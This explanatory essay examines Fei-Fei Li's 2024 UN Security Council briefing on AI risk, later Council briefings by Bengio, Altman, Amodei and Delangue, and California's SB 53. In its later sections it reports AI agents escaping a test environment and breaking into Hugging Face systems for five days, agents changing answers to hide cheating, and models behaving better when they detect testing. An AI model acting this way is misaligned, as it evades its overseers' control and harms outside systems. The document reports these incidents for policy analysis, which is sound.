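Algorithmic bias means that a system works worse for some groups of people or treats them worse. Researchers had already measured it in particular products. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. But nobody could say how much harm biased systems were doing across all the banks, employers and hospitals that used them, so Li's point about scale was fair.

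The other two briefers disagreed about disinformation. Guterres warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) could set off diplomatic crises and unrest. LeCun called predictions of a flood of AI disinformation "overblown". Evidence from that year's elections mostly supported LeCun's view. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made much of the rest cheaply without AI. However, such studies can only include fakes that somebody noticed. According to Huxiu's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), Li said in a podcast released in October 2026 that the technology used to simulate environments for robots can also produce deepfakes, and that lawyers, ethicists, policymakers and engineers should work on defences together.

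"Misuse of autonomous systems" is the vaguest item, since it could cover armed drones, cars or software. The word "misuse" also implies that a person is at fault, which leaves out systems that cause harm even when used as intended.

In a podcast interview released on 1 December 2026, Li told Walter Isaacson that it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that armed forces would not use AI. Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, presents this as a shift. In 2018, Li worked at Google, which had a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, to analyse drone footage. She backed the deal in internal emails but urged colleagues not to mention AI when they announced it. She told the *New York Times* that it was against her principles to work on anything she thought would weaponise AI.

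The two statements are compatible, since one was about her own work and the other about what armies will do. But Isaacson also asked her whether military use of AI was more dangerous than technology companies refusing to help with national security, and she declined to choose.

### What Guterres and LeCun told the Council

Guterres was much more specific about war. He said algorithms had reportedly already played a part in life-and-death decisions, and that AI-enabled cyberattacks could cripple a country's infrastructure. He found the combination of AI and nuclear weapons particularly alarming, and wanted humans to control any decision to use those weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the presidents of the two leading AI powers, had agreed to this in principle a month earlier.

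Guterres also wanted new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026, a deadline governments are going to miss. He repeated it in September 2025 and asked for a legally binding agreement, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. In September 2026 he warned about killer robots again in his farewell address to world leaders, as Aguirre noted in *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. That month the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin in November, too late to finish a treaty by the end of the year.

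LeCun was the least worried of the three briefers. He told the Council there was no evidence that current AI threatened humanity's survival, or even posed a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He had some support at the time. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did no better with a chatbot and the internet than with the internet alone. But that result soon became a poor guide as newer models came out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

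LeCun also said that current AI systems "cannot really reason or plan". The next day, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. His claim is wrong as a description of AI in late 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can pursue a goal for days.

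The clearest example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

LeCun expected AI to surpass human intellectual abilities eventually, probably within a decade or two. He said those systems would stay under human control because guardrails would shape their behaviour, much as inviolable laws would shape ours. In the July break-in, an existing developer's guardrails failed during a test the developer was running. That doesn't refute LeCun, because he was predicting how very different machines would behave.

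### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Evidence-based policymaking means basing rules on research into how large a harm is and what reduces it. Hardly anyone objects to that, but people disagree about what governments should do while the research is missing and who should have to produce it.

One reasonable argument for waiting to regulate AI is that people have been wrong about its dangers before. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A law based on that fear would have restricted an apparently harmless research tool and probably done nothing about biased hiring software.

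In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agreed that evidence is irreplaceable, but argued that governments which demand too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some risks. Researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened and are simple to count. Companies also hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to publish. Casper and his co-authors pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research to delay regulation. They proposed 15 goals for rules that would help governments find and study risks, such as requiring developers to document their systems and give outside researchers access.

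This is a serious problem for the agenda Li put to the Council. Suppose a university wants to know how often people use chatbots to plan fraud. It needs usage records, which the companies hold. More public money for research would not give it access to them, but a disclosure law might. So at least some rules have to come before the evidence.

Li came to agree with much of this. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article she co-wrote that was published in *Science* in July 2025, says that policy should speed up the production of evidence. It recommends more testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers acting in good faith.

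The two sides still disagree about what to do when a harm could be severe and permanent but the evidence for it is weak. Disclosure rules place a relatively small burden on companies, so governments can justify them on modest evidence. Blocking a model is a much greater burden, and the two sides can read the same studies and reach different conclusions because they differ on whether it would be worse to block a safe model or allow a dangerous one.

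### The California report Li co-led

In August 2024, four months before the briefing, Li opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harms. She argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models and hurt open-source and academic research, while doing nothing about bias and deepfakes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September and announced that Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace would help the state develop a better approach.

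Li and her colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and is a much better guide to Li's views on risk than her speech. They accepted forecasts, simulations and experience with other technologies as evidence, as well as harms already observed. They noted that people can know a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. They also wrote that evidence of AI's contribution to biological and other weapons risks, and to concerns about loss of control, had grown since their March draft. Like Casper and his co-authors, they used the history of tobacco as a warning.

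They didn't endorse a particular bill. But in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took up several of their recommendations and came into force in January 2026:

| The report's recommendation | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies should disclose more about safety | Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and a report when they release a new frontier model |
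| Companies should report serious incidents | They must tell the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | It protects employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Outsiders should test models, with legal protection | It requires neither outside testing nor protection for testers, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
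| Thresholds should fit the purpose of each rule | It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the most duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |

Because outside testing is missing, the public learns mostly what companies have found out about themselves. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Agents could break into another company's computers for five days without clearly meeting either definition.

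The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. This is close to what Li asked of governments in New York, but building the cluster will require separate funding.

### What the Council heard in 2025 and 2026

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, briefed the Council on 24 September 2025, at the same meeting as Choi. He said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people. The US delegate, whose country had organised the meeting at which Li spoke nine months earlier, described "so-called 'existential risks'" as one of several ideological fixations that endanger progress.

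Bengio returned to the Council on 23 September 2026, by then co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel. France had invited him and three chief executives: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, although members had held an informal dialogue on AI three weeks before, according to NYU CIC's *Aware but Unwired*. Bengio told them that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating.

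The entries below compare the later briefers' concerns and requests with Li's. Those for 2026 mostly follow Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Briefer | Main dangers | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Li, 2024 | Bias, disinformation, misuse of autonomous systems | A global research agenda to guide policy |
| Bengio, 2025 | Loss of control, malicious use, concentration of power | Far more safety research, and substantial government oversight |
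| Bengio, 2026 | The same three | Licences for frontier AI, a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them |
| Altman, 2026 | Loss of control, concentration of power | Common testing standards, fast incident reports, secure channels for warnings |
| Amodei, 2026 | Misuse, especially for biological weapons, and loss of control | A ban on using AI to develop such weapons, ways to verify commitments, common tests |
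| Delangue, 2026 | Powerful AI in too few hands | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did, and more open-source tools |

Li had also raised concentration, but mainly as a question of who benefits from AI and whose values it reflects. Altman worried that a person, company or country might use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else.

The bigger change is in the burden of proof. Li wanted researchers to measure the harms so that governments could act on them. Altman said companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). On that view, missing evidence is a reason for a company to stop. He also said that no catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, that would rule out training any frontier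 model, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. Requiring a "strong case" is more workable, but somebody has to judge whether a company has made one.

Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). In an essay that June, he had already called for mandatory third-party testing and said governments should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

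There is reason to be suspicious of chief executives who ask for rules, since strict standards can keep smaller competitors out and warnings about a product's power also advertise it. ABC News pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. Bengio acknowledged that many people saw the warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. That is a good answer about the incidents, but it doesn't help governments decide which of the companies' proposals to adopt.

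The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected global regulation of AI. Since the United States can veto any Council resolution, the briefers had little chance of getting binding international rules.

### Li's call for independent benchmarks

Li was not at the 2026 meeting, but Bloomberg Television interviewed her the day before. iFeng's *李飞飞谈AI安全* (2026) reports that she said companies' own researchers can assess individual models, but that this does not replace wider standards. She wanted independent bodies and the public sector, including universities, to set benchmarks, and industry and government to share responsibility. Asked about existential risk, she said it depends on how people choose to develop, govern and use AI, and compared AI with electricity, steam engines and modern transport.

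The comparison works better for misuse than for loss of control, since a steam engine can explode but can't hide its mistakes from the engineer. Li has also worried about overreaction. In August 2026 she warned that a public backlash threatened technological progress around the world, according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI* (2026).

Her request for benchmarks is more practical than her request for a global research agenda. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that lets people compare different systems or track one system over time. Independent benchmarks would supply some of the evidence that Li told the Council was missing. They would also help with Altman's test, because a company could no longer choose all the questions it had to answer. But nobody would have to act on a bad score. Unlike Amodei, Li did not ask for a power to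 block models, at least in iFeng's report of the interview.

Benchmarks can also mislead. A developer can train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, and a model that can detect testing may behave better during a test than it would otherwise. Li knows the first problem well from the ImageNet contest, a benchmark that academics ran and companies took seriously. In 2015 the organisers barred the Chinese company Baidu for a year because its team had used extra accounts to test its system on the contest server about 200 times in six months, when the rules allowed two attempts a week.
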